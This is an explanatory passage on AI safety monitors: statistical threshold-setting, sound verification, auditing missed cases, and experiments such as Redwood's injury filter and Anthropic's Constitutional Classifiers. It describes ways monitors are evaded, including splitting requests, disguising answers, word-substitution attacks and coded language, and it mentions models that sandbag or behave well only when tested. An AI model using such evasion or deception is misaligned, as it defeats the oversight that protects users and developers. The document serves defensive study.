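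Some worries about AI systems themselves also concern the difference between what a model did and what it would have done in other circumstances. A model that is sandbagging deliberately performs below its ability, and a model with evaluation awareness may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

Xu derives a limit on how well any monitor can do with one transcript. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks that the monitor blocks and the share of clean transcripts that it approves, so guessing scores 50%. Let A be the set of transcripts that the monitor approves, P₀(A) the probability that a clean run produces a transcript in A, and P₁(A) the same probability for a leaking run. Then

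balanced accuracy = ½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

The total variation distance between clean and leaking transcripts is the largest value that the difference in the last bracket can take over all choices of A. It is 1 if the two distributions don't overlap and 0 if they are identical. When it is 0, every monitor scores 50%. Combining a hundred monitors doesn't help, because their joint verdict still depends only on the transcript.

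To create this situation, Xu drew two values from the same small pool and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the customer. Nine language models, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 50.5%. When told to imagine a second run and compare it with the first, they averaged 50.4%, and in most cases they imagined the same value again. The average rose to 90.0% when Xu ran the system a second time with the other customer's data changed and told the models what to compare. Without those instructions, it was 65.8%.

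The models also made poor use of evidence that was in the transcript. In another version of the test, the leaked value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100%, while the nine models averaged 60.9%. Adding a sentence that asked whether the value was the right kind raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8% for the seven models that Xu tested with and without it. Newer models may do much better on this version, but the 50% limit still applies to them when the transcripts are indistinguishable.

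Repeating the system's run can work much like repeating a round of Rabin's test. In Xu's setup, each run draws the other customer's value at random from four possibilities. A leak stays hidden only if all k runs draw the same value, which happens with probability 4^(1−k), so each extra run makes a miss four times less likely. When the models compared only the stated value, they reached a balanced accuracy of 88.4% with two runs, 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight, whereas reading one transcript eight times would have left them at chance.

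This method requires knowing where a leak might appear. When the models compared only the requested value, they caught 99.7% of leaks there but only 1.4% of leaks in a detail the assistant mentioned in passing. When they looked for any difference, they caught 90.4% of leaks in the passing detail but also flagged 75.7% of clean cases, because the assistant's wording varies from run to run. The method could also fail if an AI system recognized a rerun and behaved well only then. Xu tested the method on leaks and on flattery of the user's opinions, and describes sandbagging and evaluation awareness only as analogies.

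### Passing only what is proved safe

Software engineers already use monitors that pass only what they can prove safe. Static analysis automatically examines a program's code without running it. An analyzer is "sound" for a type of fault if it never passes a program that contains that fault. It can't examine every possible run individually, so it uses over-approximation, which means reasoning about a simpler set of behaviors that is certain to include all the real ones.

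Suppose a program has ten memory slots, numbered 0 to 9, and writing outside them would corrupt other data. The program takes a number x between 0 and 4 and writes to slot 2x. An analyzer that tracks only the lowest and highest possible values computes that 2x is between 0 and 8. Every run is therefore safe, and the analyzer passes the program.

Now suppose that x is between 0 and 9, and the program writes to slot x + (9 − x). That is always slot 9, so the program is harmless. But the analyzer calculates a range of 0 to 9 for each part, and so a range of 0 to 18 for the sum. It can't rule out a bad write, so it flags the program. It can't make the opposite error of passing a harmful program, because it passes a program only if the whole calculated range is safe, and the true slot number is always in that range.

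A more precise analyzer would detect that the two x's cancel out. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and the same is true of whether a program will ever write outside its memory. An analyzer that always finishes and never misses an unsafe program must therefore flag some harmless ones. Engineers can reduce false alarms by running several sound analyzers and passing a program if any of them proves it safe. As with Rabin's rounds, this adds no misses. Many commercial tools still give up soundness, partly because developers stop using tools that raise too many false alarms.

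The Linux operating system uses an analyzer every day that is designed to be sound. Linux lets users load small programs into its core, but a verifier first checks them and rejects any it can't prove safe, including some harmless ones. Bugs in the verifier have occasionally let dangerous programs through, but engineers could find and fix those bugs, as with the faults in Anthropic's sandboxes.

Checking a proof is often much easier than finding one, so a monitor can check proofs found by an untrusted AI system. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Requiring all of them to agree protects against a bug in one, and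 a valid proof should still pass. But even perfect checkers would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so the communities separately confirmed that the statement in the code was the Riemann hypothesis.

A programming agent could likewise submit a proof along with its code, and a monitor could reject any code whose proof fails. This works for properties with exact definitions, such as never writing outside a block of memory or opening a file outside a certain folder. Static analysis can even rule out leaks that no single transcript reveals, because it covers all possible runs. If engineers prove that the software around an assistant can fetch only the current customer's records, the assistant can't leak another customer's stored address.

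Proofs about neural networks themselves are much narrower. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no change smaller than a certain size will alter the classifier's answer for a particular picture. Each proof covers only that picture and one type of change. One method calculates the range of possible values at each layer of the network, much as the analyzer did for the slot number. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so in a large network the method often fails to prove anything, even when the answer is stable.

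Dung and Mai say broader proofs are difficult because neural networks are highly nonlinear statistical models of often chaotic processes such as human behavior. They also point out that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow, so a system could satisfy it and still cause a catastrophe. Many dangers don't have even a narrow formal definition. Whether an answer about viruses would help someone build a weapon depends on what that person already knows, what equipment they have and what else they can find out. Nobody has turned this into a statement that a computer could prove, so a monitor that required a proof would have to flag every answer about viruses.

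## Setting a threshold for a chosen miss rate

A developer who can't prove that an exchange is harmless has to rely on a classifier's score, and some misses are then unavoidable. The developer can still decide how many to accept, say 1% of dangerous cases. Among all the monitors that stay within that limit, the best is the one with the fewest false alarms. For a limit α, the problem is to

minimize the false-alarm rate, subject to miss rate ≤ α

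Statisticians call this a Neyman-Pearson problem, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who solved it in 1933. Unlike the cost rule, it doesn't require base rates or error costs. In *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, Scott and Nowak (2005) consider this an advantage when costs are hard to state objectively, such as those of a missed tumor and an unnecessary examination. They add that base rates in training data are often wrong. For example, cancer is far more common among patients at a cancer research hospital than in the general population.

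Scott and Nowak limit false alarms and minimize misses, but note that the two can be swapped. For software that detects network break-ins, they suggest a limit that matches the number of alerts the staff can examine. A developer who limits misses instead cannot control the workload in this way.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

Neyman and Pearson proved that the best monitor ranks cases by their likelihood ratio, which is the share of dangerous cases that look like the case in question divided by the share of harmless cases that look like it. The monitor flags cases from the highest ratio down until its miss rate is within the limit.

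Suppose requests to a chemistry assistant come in four kinds:

| Kind of request | Share of dangerous requests | Share of harmless requests | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a weapon recipe | 60% | 0.1% | 600 |
| Asks for one step of a recipe | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| Asks about toxic chemicals in general | 9% | 9% | 1 |
| Anything else | 1% | 89.9% | 0.01 |

With a miss-rate limit of 10%, the monitor flags the top two kinds of request and has a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. With a limit of 1%, it must also flag general questions about toxic chemicals, and the false-alarm rate rises to 10.1%. It would have to flag every request to avoid missing any dangerous ones. Flagging the kinds in any other order would do worse, because the monitor would flag more harmless requests for each dangerous one it caught.

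Nobody knows these shares for every possible text, so the developer must use a classifier's score instead of the ratio. A score that ranks cases in the same order as the ratio works just as well. If the ranking is poor, the developer can still keep misses within the limit, but with more false alarms.

### Ranking known dangerous examples

Setting the threshold at the score that 99% of collected dangerous examples reach does not reliably limit the miss rate to 1%, because a threshold that only just meets the limit on one sample is about as likely to be too lax as too strict. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets and each time set the threshold so that the error they wanted to limit was at most 5% in the data. The true error rate was above 5% in about half of the simulations.

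One form of Neyman-Pearson classification sets the threshold with a margin that depends on the number of examples. The developer sets aside n dangerous examples that were not used to train the classifier, scores them and ranks the scores. The most cautious choice is to put the threshold at the lowest score, so that the monitor flags all n.

To see what this guarantees, let q be the score that a share α of all dangerous cases falls below. The miss rate exceeds α only if the threshold is above q. Since the threshold is the lowest of the n scores, all n examples must then have scored above q. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so if the examples are independent,

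chance that the miss rate exceeds α = (1 − α)^n

For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05, which means that

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

The developer needs 299 examples for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the number is 3 divided by the limit. Anthropic tested Claude Code's auto mode on 52 dangerous actions, which could support a limit no lower than about 5.6%, even with the threshold at the lowest score.

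As with learned Bloom filters, a single ordinary-looking example can make this threshold too low to be practical. With more examples, the developer can let a few score below the threshold. If the threshold is the k-th lowest score, the miss rate exceeds α only when fewer than k examples score below q, so

chance that the miss rate exceeds α = Σ (from j = 0 to k − 1) C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. At 95% confidence, the numbers of examples needed are:

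| Limit on the miss rate | Threshold at the lowest score | Threshold at the second-lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

With 1,000 examples and a limit of 1%, the threshold can be the fifth-lowest score. Four examples then fall below it, so the measured miss rate is 0.4%. If ten fell below it, the measured miss rate would be exactly 1%, but the true miss rate would exceed 1% about 58% of the time.

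There may not be that many examples of real dangers. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 records preceded a killing. They used half of the 60 for training, which left 30 to set the threshold. They concluded that a miss rate of up to 20%, with 90% confidence, might be reasonable for political scientists willing to accept a false-alarm rate of up to 40%.

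The examples must also be independent, so a large data set can contain far fewer usable examples than it appears to. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes that monitor AI agents. In one test, an agent worked in a web program for managing customer records, and 173 runs produced 2,237 moments at which the probe could raise an alarm. Moments from the same task resemble one another, so Gao counted tasks instead. Gao wanted to limit false alarms, which requires as many harmless examples as the same limit on misses requires dangerous ones. A limit of 5% requires 59 examples and a limit of 10% requires 29, but the data for setting the threshold contained only 23 independent harmless tasks, so Gao set no threshold. Likewise, 299 rewordings of ten dangerous requests provide much closer to ten independent examples than to 299.

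### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee but needs fewer examples. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents the method for any measure of error that never increases as a system becomes more cautious. A monitor's miss rate meets this condition because lowering the threshold never adds a miss.

To limit misses, the developer scores n dangerous examples and counts, for each possible threshold, how many the monitor would miss. If it would miss M of them, the developer computes

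(M + 1) / (n + 1)

and chooses the highest threshold for which this is at most α. The added 1 treats the next dangerous case as if the monitor were certain to miss it. With 1,000 examples and a limit of 1%, M can be 9, since 10/1,001 is just under 1%.

The proof for misses assumes that the next dangerous case is of the same kind as the n examples, so it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all n + 1 scores. When M examples score below the threshold, the monitor misses the new case only if its score is among the M + 1 lowest. The probability of a miss is therefore at most (M + 1)/(n + 1), which the developer has kept within α.

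If M is 0, the condition becomes 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, so 99 examples are enough for a limit of 1%, and 999 for a limit of 0.1%, about a third of the numbers above. However, this limits only the average miss rate over all the sets of examples the developer might have collected. With 99 examples and the threshold at the lowest score, the miss rate averages 1%, but a particular developer's monitor has a 37% chance (0.99^99) of exceeding 1%. A developer who will deploy one monitor against a catastrophic danger should probably prefer the 299 examples.

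Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines growths in medical images of the gut. They set a 10% limit on the share of each growth that the software could miss. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it exceeded 10% in many of the splits.

All these methods require scores with enough different values to offer a choice of thresholds. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to rate how suspicious emails were, and used the conformal method to limit false alarms to 1%. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores across the whole collection. The threshold that met the limit caught 56.4% of malicious and spam emails. A looser one caught 88.7%, but its false-alarm rate was 1.5%. When the researchers allowed some randomness, GPT-4o's answers varied between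 runs, so averaging them gave finer scores. Averaging three such runs instead of using one raised the number of different scores from 33 to 105 and the share caught from 28.5% to 73.2%.

Coarse scores could be even more awkward for a developer who wants to limit misses. If one of the 299 dangerous examples scores 0, the lowest possible score, then the only threshold that catches all 299 is 0, which flags every input.

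### Monitoring a model as it writes

A monitor that repeatedly checks a model's output as it appears can stop a dangerous answer partway through, but each check can also raise a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, Gao calculates that ten checks flag 40% of harmless tasks. The developer therefore has to set the threshold using whole outputs instead of single checks.

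In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for a chosen miss rate using a simple monitor. A separate verifier model scores the text so far after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. They set the threshold by conformal risk control or by a stricter method whose guarantee holds with a chosen confidence. Their main experiments, however, limited false alarms.

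They compared this design with the e-valuator, a sequential test by Sadhuka and colleagues. After each step, the e-valuator estimates how many times more probable the scores so far would be if the output were bad than if it were good. For a good output, the true ratio has an expected value of 1 at every step, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To limit false alarms to 5% of good outputs, the e-valuator therefore raises an alarm when its estimate reaches 20. But the true ratio is unknown, and estimating it requires a separately trained model for each step. In one experiment, this version exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%. A second version uses additional good examples to set the alarm threshold.

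Two of the experiments used step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved 26%, and an alarm was correct if the final answer was wrong. Another used conversations in which people hired to attack a model tried to get harmful answers from it. The last used FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate results for a false-alarm limit of 20%. The last two columns show how far into an output the alarm came, on average:

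| Outputs | Caught by fixed threshold | Caught by e-valuator | Alarm point, fixed threshold | Alarm point, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's mathematics | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Claude's mathematics | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm exchanges | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Attack conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The fixed threshold did about as well as the more elaborate test on three of the four. On the attack conversations, it raised alarms much earlier but missed 68% of the harmful ones. The average alarm point includes only the outputs each monitor caught, so the fixed threshold's alarms may seem earlier partly because it missed conversations that turned harmful late.

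Schirmer and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two rows mainly to the verifiers. The FineHarm verifier was trained on similar exchanges from the same collection, while the verifier for the attack conversations was a general-purpose safety classifier. Both monitors in the attack experiment had guarantees that covered false alarms but not misses.

In an appendix, Schirmer and colleagues limited misses instead, though only for the mathematics problems. The miss rate stayed within the chosen limits, but strict limits caused many false alarms. They had no comparison because they knew of no other monitor for language models that guaranteed a miss rate. The e-valuator can't guarantee one because its test controls only false alarms.

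False alarms were more common with Claude than with Mistral, probably partly because Claude made fewer mistakes. That left fewer bad examples for setting the threshold, so a larger margin was needed. A strong model's mistakes may also look more like correct work. Either would make it harder to monitor advanced AI systems, whose dangerous outputs may be both rare and hard to recognize.

### What the guarantee assumes

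These guarantees cover new cases of the same kind as the examples. Bista and colleagues tested a change in kind by setting a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on legitimate emails from one collection, then applying it to legitimate emails from another. One of their classifiers wrongly flagged 2.1% of the second group. In one of Gao's experiments, agents read tool results containing hidden malicious instructions, and thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10% gave rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. Gao calculated that if the new tasks had been like the old ones, even the 18.7% rate would have had less than a 0.2% chance of occurring.

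When the cases change, the error rate can rise from α to at most α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old cases and the new ones. The same change can therefore multiply a low miss rate by more than a high one. A distance of 0.01 could double a miss rate of 1%, but it could raise a miss rate of 0.1% elevenfold.

Changing the monitored model or the classifier can have the same effect. Bista and colleagues advise developers to score a fresh set of examples and set a new threshold after every update to the classifier.

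The limit also applies to the average over all dangerous cases, so a monitor can meet it while failing completely on one kind. If 1% of dangerous requests are in a language the classifier can't read, the monitor could miss every one of them and still meet a 1% limit. Gao found a similar imbalance in false alarms. At one threshold, a monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging program Slack.

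Wrong labels can make the threshold too low or too high. If a harmless request is mislabeled as dangerous, it may have the lowest score in the dangerous set and pull the threshold down, causing many false alarms. If labelers miss subtle dangerous requests, the set will contain only obvious ones, and the threshold will be too high. The second mistake is worse for a one-sided monitor and harder to notice, because the classifier may well miss the same requests the labelers missed.

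Finally, the chosen miss rate holds only if nobody is choosing inputs to defeat the monitor. Someone who rewords a request until it passes is selecting cases that score below the threshold, and using more ordinary examples to set the threshold does not protect against that.

### Measuring misses in live traffic

These assumptions may fail after release, so a developer will want to check the miss rate in live use. This is much harder than checking the false alarm rate. Reviewers can find false alarms by reading the flagged exchanges, but the misses are among the exchanges that the monitor passed, and someone who got dangerous help has no reason to report it.

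The most direct check is to have people read a random sample of passed exchanges. Suppose they read 3,000 and find nothing dangerous. If a share x of all passed exchanges were dangerous, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − x)^3,000, which falls to 5% when x is about 0.1%. This is the "rule of three", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes for drug trials. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the 95% upper confidence limit on its frequency is about 3/n.

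A limit of 0.1% allows 10,000 dangerous exchanges among 10 million that the monitor passes. If only 10 of the 10 million were dangerous, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 0.3% chance of including any of them. Showing that fewer than 10 dangerous exchanges got through would take a random sample of about 3 million with no dangerous exchanges in it.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most of the researchers were employees of the company that makes Ash. Six conversations involved suicide or self-harm, and in all six Ash had told the user where to get help. By the rule of three, we can say with about 95% confidence that Ash failed to do this when needed in at most 0.5% of all conversations. The same data give a much looser bound on how often Ash fails in conversations that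 involve suicide or self-harm, because the sample included only six of them.

The researchers also used a language model to flag risky conversations for clinicians. It flagged all six risky conversations, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 0% to 45.9%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would require 299 risky conversations, and at this base rate of 1%, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 conversations to find them. At a base rate of one in a million, reviewers would have to read about 300 million.

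Reviewers can use their time better by concentrating on the passed exchanges that look most suspicious. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes dividing content into bands by classifier score, taking a random sample from each band, and weighting each band's results by its size. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people make the final judgment. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also favors more suspicious cases within each band and corrects for this in the estimate.

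Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million passed exchanges score just below the threshold, and 20 of those are dangerous. If reviewers read 1,500 exchanges from this band, they can expect to find 3, which scales up to the correct estimate of 20. A sample of 3,000 from all traffic would probably contain none of the 20. But if the reviewers draw their other 1,500 from the remaining 9.99 million exchanges and find nothing dangerous, there could still be up to 20,000 dangerous exchanges in that group. The method works well for near misses but poorly for dangerous exchanges that the classifier scores as completely harmless. Stamatis and colleagues checked for near misses. In 318 conversations that their language model had rated only slightly suspicious, they found none in which Ash had failed to offer help when it should have.

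A developer can also plant known dangerous test cases in live traffic and count how many the monitor flags. Real dangerous cases are rare, but the developer can plant as many test cases as necessary, and nobody has to read millions of harmless exchanges to find them. If the monitor flags all of 299 independent test cases, its miss rate on cases of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence. Planted cases also test the whole system, including whether a flag leads to the right response.

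A weakness of planted test requests is that the measured miss rate depends on which ones the developer chooses. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in blunt and indirect versions. At the same threshold, one widely used safety classifier flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. A developer could get almost any detection rate between those two figures by changing the mix of blunt and indirect requests.

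Random audits of real cases find too few dangerous ones, and planted cases, though plentiful, may not resemble real ones. Developers can combine the two methods by modeling new test cases on the misses that audits uncover. For example, one of Ash's users invented a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colors for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, Ash's safety classifier didn't react. A developer could now plant conversations in similar codes, which few testers would have thought to do before reading a real one.

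## Experiments on safety classifiers tuned to miss little

In 2022, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, reported on its attempt to build a filter that never missed. Real catastrophes are too rare to provide training examples, so its researchers used physical injuries to characters in stories as a harmless substitute. They could collect thousands of these and pay people to label them. Later experiments, mostly at Anthropic, applied similar filters to information about real weapons.

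### Redwood's injury filter

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe a system in which a language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and a classifier scores how likely the new sentence is to involve an injury. If the score is too high, the system discards the sentence and the language model writes another. The researchers leaned toward caution even in the training data, where they counted a sentence as involving an injury if a labeler answered "unsure".

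The researchers lowered the threshold as far as they could without making the stories noticeably worse, rather than setting it to meet a fixed miss rate. Human raters compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, so a 50% preference for the filtered ones would mean that the filter did no harm. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that this figure would stay above 48%, which was a score of about 0.2%. If the score were a true probability, then under the cost rule that threshold would suit someone who considered a miss about 500 times as bad as a false alarm.

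The final version of the classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of 100,033 story excerpts, a miss rate of 0.08%. The true miss rate for excerpts of this kind is below about 0.26% with 95% confidence. The false-alarm rate was 24.5%, so only about 9% of the excerpts the classifier flagged contained an injury.

Raters preferred the filtered stories to unfiltered text 49.4% of the time, even though the filter discarded a quarter of all harmless sentences. A story can continue in many equally good ways, and the system tried again until a sentence passed, so a false alarm did little more than add some computing time. The classifier rejected 50% to 60% of the proposed sentences, so the system needed between two and two and a half tries on average.

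Replacing a rejected output with a new one works only when one output is about as good as another. A chemist who asks a chatbot how to dispose of a toxic compound needs specific information, so every new attempt will contain much the same content and probably trigger the classifier again. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of their filter's reliability to the strict thresholds that story writing allowed, and said that other tasks might not allow them.

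The classifier did much worse against people trying to beat it. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier scored as harmless, and the researchers added these to the training data. For the last round, they gave the contractors a tool that suggested replacement words to lower the score. Retraining doubled the time a contractor using the tool needed to find a new miss, from 13 to 26 minutes. Retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary excerpts, where every version of the classifier missed two or three injuries.

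After the paper came out, a team member took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a sentence in which a character dies gruesomely. The classifier gave it a score of 0.10%, below even the strict threshold. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (2022) acknowledged that the classifier was not robust to attack and that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had mostly learned telltale signs of the contractors' tricks. Redwood had also told the contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they wrote mainly borderline injuries, and the training data contained few blatant ones.

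### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's researchers built filters to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every dangerous question in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains that making a weapon takes many steps, and that a novice needs a detailed, correct answer at each one. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting such an answer at each step, the chance of getting all the answers for ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because one trick gets every answer.

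The classifiers learn from written rules, which the researchers call a constitution. The rules list content to allow, such as high-school chemistry, and content to block, such as ways of acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model not trained to refuse writes many questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new training data.

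One classifier reads the user's prompt. Another reads the model's answer as it appears, updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word), and stops the answer if the score crosses the threshold.

Anthropic first tested a prototype with red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. One report looked like a success, but its author had benefited from a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier was triggered. The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

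The researchers then greatly expanded the list of harmless content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. The improved classifiers covered the same subject matter as the prototype and had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%. They also stopped more attacks than the prototype did in a sample from the red-teaming program. Improving a classifier can therefore lower both error rates, whereas moving its threshold only trades one error for the other. But the red-teamers had written those attacks against the prototype, and might have found other weaknesses in the improved version.

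The results Anthropic publicized most came from a third version, which covered only chemical weapons. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The increase in refusals amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant. It is also not directly comparable with the prototype's 44%, because the prototype covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons too.

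Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for these classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. One limit allowed at most a 0.5-point increase in refusals on ordinary multi-turn conversations. Choosing thresholds this way is a Neyman-Pearson problem with the false-alarm rate as the constraint. The classifiers let few attacks through, but their builders set no limit on the miss rate.

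In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of the system for a week. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier to attack than a real product would be, because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, the earlier test, in which 4.4% of prepared attacks succeeded, did not measure how long the system would withstand people who could study its responses and try again.

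### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further red-teaming showed that attackers could exploit the separation between prompt and answer classifiers. They could split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this in their 2026 paper with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. They then reduced the computation the system needed, first with a cascade and then with a probe.

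They paid red-teamers to attack each system and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table sets the computing cost of the oldest system at 100:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 100,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost |
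|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with a probe as first stage | 1 in 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier halved both the vulnerability rate and the refusals but took 50% more compute to run. The cascade kept those gains with less than a fifth of the compute, partly because the researchers also switched to newer, more efficient classifiers. The probe in the final system cut compute by another factor of eight but raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%.

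Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the 0.05% refusal rate an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% figure from 2025. The drop is about 32% from the 0.073% in the table, which Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design.

The vulnerability counts are small. If the final system were as vulnerable as the cascade before it, red-teamers making 198,000 queries would find one vulnerability or none about half the time. The evidence that the newer designs beat the oldest is stronger, since the three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. But the systems guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the prizes and half of the target questions during the testing.

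These rates also describe only attacks by the people who took part. Nobody in the official program found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. No one had found a universal jailbreak for the final system after about 1,700 hours of attacks, but that can't establish a miss rate against an attacker with more time or a new idea. Developers can't set a threshold for a chosen miss rate on future attacks, because they would need examples of those attacks to do it.

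### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose the first stage of a cascade misses 0.5% of dangerous exchanges and escalates 10% of harmless ones. The second stage misses 2% of the dangerous exchanges that reach it and refuses 0.5% of the harmless ones. A dangerous exchange is blocked only if both stages flag it, so

miss rate = 1 − 0.995 × 0.98 = 2.49%

false-alarm rate = 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.05%

The 0.5% that the first stage misses is final, however good the second classifier is.

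The first stage's false alarms mostly just cost computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost per exchange as

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage escalates. (They ignore dangerous exchanges because these are such a small part of real traffic.) In the two-classifier cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or about 43% of the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for about 77% of that total, so a cheaper first stage could save far more than a stricter one. A probe costs almost nothing, and it escalated 5.5% of traffic, which brings the total down to about 5.5%. This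 explains the eightfold saving in the table.

A developer who wants fewer misses should therefore make the first stage as one-sided as the computing budget allows. If lowering its threshold in the example cuts its misses from 0.5% to 0.1% and doubles escalations to 20%, the cascade's miss rate falls to 2.1%, and computation rises by about a quarter with the two-classifier design. Refusals may rise a little because the second stage will wrongly refuse some of the extra exchanges, but they can't exceed what the second stage would refuse if it read all traffic. Lowering the second stage's threshold instead would turn every additional false alarm into a refusal.

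Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that, at some settings, a cascade does slightly better than its stronger classifier alone. They attributed this to the two classifiers making different mistakes. A first stage with a low threshold then clears many harmless exchanges that the second would have refused, but few dangerous ones that it would have caught. The developer can therefore lower the second threshold without increasing refusals overall. The researchers warn that the advantage may disappear under attack, because if an attacker can reliably fool the weaker first stage, the stronger one never checks the exchange.

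### Probes that reuse the model's own activity

A language model produces thousands of numbers at each layer for each token it processes. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

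Scores can jump from one token to the next, and a single jump over the threshold would cut off a harmless answer. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that only a sustained signal counted. Some dangerous answers also begin harmlessly. Because each training example had one label for the whole exchange, ordinary training would have led the probe to give harmless openings high scores. The researchers addressed this by giving the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores.

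On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe and classifier shared fewer blind spots. The final system therefore uses the probe's score twice, first to decide whether to escalate an exchange and again in the final decision.

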